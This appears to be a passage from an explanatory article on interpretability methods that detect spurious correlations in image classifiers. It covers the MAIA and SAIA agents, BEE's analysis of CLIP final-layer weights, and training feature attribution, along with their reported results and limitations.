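They also tried to repair a skin cancer classifier that relied on red skin, plasters and rulers. They found that 40 of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output matched these features, and switched those neurons off. The classifier remained highly sensitive to the features, and reddening the images still lowered its accuracy on harmless spots by more than 20 per cent. Retraining it on images with added artefacts worked much better. A search can evidently find neurons for a feature without finding every part of the network that represents it.

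### Agents that run their own experiments

The 2019 researchers noticed noodles in a plot, formed a hypothesis and tested it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) automated this cycle with MAIA, an agent that used the language model GPT-4V. MAIA wrote short programs that called tools to find the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate a neuron or logit, generate images from text, edit existing images and run the images through the network. It used the results to revise its hypothesis and tried again.

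MAIA can distinguish the feature that activates a neuron from features that merely appear with it. For a neuron that responds to photographs of noodles in woks, it might start with the photographs that activate the neuron most and guess "wok". It could then generate images of an empty wok and a plate of noodles. If only the noodles activated the neuron, MAIA would change its answer to "noodles".

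Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on a network trained to recognize four breeds of dog. In the training images, each breed usually appeared with a particular kind of background, and the test images changed the pairings. From the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer, MAIA chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. The researchers then trained a new output layer on these neurons alone, still using the biased images:

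| Neurons in use | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|
| All 512, original network | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical method, using unbiased images | 86.5% |

MAIA nearly matched the result obtained with unbiased images, although it had seen none. It was instructed to look for neurons that work reliably, but it had to work out what each neuron responded to. The dogs and backgrounds were computer-generated, and this kind of correlation is easier to guess than a shark detector's response to baseballs.

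In a second, more open-ended experiment, the researchers gave MAIA the name of an ImageNet class and asked it to find settings in which the classifier did badly. They reported that this found only broad categories of failure. For "flagpole", MAIA found no difference between settings, although another network had often given that label to photographs without a flagpole. MAIA's task was to find flagpoles that the classifier misses, so it had little reason to look at pictures without one. The image generator was also unreliable at producing the pictures an agent needs to test a misleading correlation, which show one thing without its usual companion, such as a flagpole without a flag.

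MAIA also tended to confirm its first guess and to draw conclusions from a few images, so Rott Shaham and colleagues recommend human supervision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has an extra check. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings", a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for images of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere. If the network's scores for the two groups of images are too similar, SAIA has to revise the conclusion. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

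Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each an object detector whose score drops when a chosen attribute is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better than MAIA's did. They also beat the best of ten independent runs without the check, so extra attempts alone don't explain SAIA's advantage.

Ten more models depended on two attributes. Five required both, for example a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of the five. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both in just one. MAIA never found both. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops once it has found one explanation that works. A classifier that recognizes woks by their shape or by noodles resembles the either-attribute models, so an agent might report the shape and miss the noodles.

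SAIA also examined two widely used models and reported correlations that Li and colleagues say nobody had documented before. CLIP recognizes teachers partly by classrooms, and the object detector YOLOv8 detects pedestrians more strongly near crosswalks. No person proposed these correlations, but a language model would readily think of them. SAIA did worse on artificial models with unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that responds to men, and Li and colleagues think the language model's own expectations are a likely reason. Both agents used language models far behind the current ones, and newer versions would probably reason better. But SAIA's check compares pictures that all contain the object, so it can't show whether a classroom alone would produce the label "teacher". Li and colleagues also leave it to people to decide whether a correlation is harmful.

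*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of the MAIA agent to name the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The agent must settle on a label after at most 25 rounds of experiments. This could replace much of the manual naming, but even a correct name doesn't establish whether a class should depend on the feature.

### Reading correlations from the weights

Agents and patch tests examine a network by running images through it, but *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, showed that some correlations are visible in the weights of the final layer. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so their method, BEE, puts a new final layer on top of CLIP and initially sets the weights for each class to the vector for the class's name. Training on ImageNet then moves these weights towards whatever helps to recognize the training photographs.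 If the weights for "fire truck" move towards the vector for "firemen", the layer has probably learned to use firemen as evidence of a fire truck.

The candidates come from the training photographs. One program writes captions for them, another extracts key phrases, and a language model and a dictionary remove phrases related to any of the classes. BEE then scores each remaining phrase c for each class k:

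score = wₖ · c − (the lowest value of w · c for any class)

Suppose "firemen" has a dot product of 0.30 with "fire truck" and −0.05 with the class it fits worst. Its score for "fire truck" is the difference, 0.35. A phrase like "close-up picture", whose dot products are between 0.28 and 0.30 for all classes, scores at most 0.02. BEE ranks the phrases for each class and cuts off the list where the scores level out.

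To test three of the results, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each prompt and checked by hand that they showed what the prompt asked for. The table gives the percentage of images with each label:

| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct label without the addition | Correct label with it | Label that BEE predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | Fire truck: 93.4 |
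| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | American lobster: 37.2 |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | Crossword: 36.6 |

The last column is the better evidence, because adding anything to a picture can make the animal smaller or less prominent. Firemen passed this test clearly. The shrimp result is less clear, since more than half of the images got neither the correct label nor the predicted one. Some of these may have been labelled "carbonara" because they included pasta. Other networks made fewer mistakes on the same images. An ordinary ResNet50 recognized 30 per cent of the peafowl next to firemen, and a newer transformer, Swin-B, recognized 82 per cent. The researchers chose which examples to present, so these results don't show how many of BEE's phrases would pass the test.

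BEE doesn't need photographs that the classifier gets wrong, which helps when the test set has the same correlations as the training set. It can also find features that nobody suspected, as long as they appear in the captions. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours, after which training and checking a new final layer takes about two minutes. However, BEE can miss many misleading features because it removes phrases related to any class. "Baseball" is an ImageNet class, and "noodles" might be removed because carbonara is one. Moayeri and colleagues found that misleading features are often core features of another class, so this filter may exclude many of the most important candidates. To keep such phrases, someone would have to decide for each class which ones belong to the object.

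The weights also don't show which training photographs led the classifier to rely on firemen. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a method that could help. Given one prediction, it looks for training photographs that push the network's weights in a similar direction, then highlights the parts of those photographs responsible for the similarity. Bacha and George report that it exposed shortcuts based on small patches in the training images that conventional attribution had missed. For a frying pan that InceptionV1 labels "wok", the method might highlight noodles in the wok photographs. That would support the usual explanation of the noodle case, although counting the wok photographs that contain noodles would be a more direct test.
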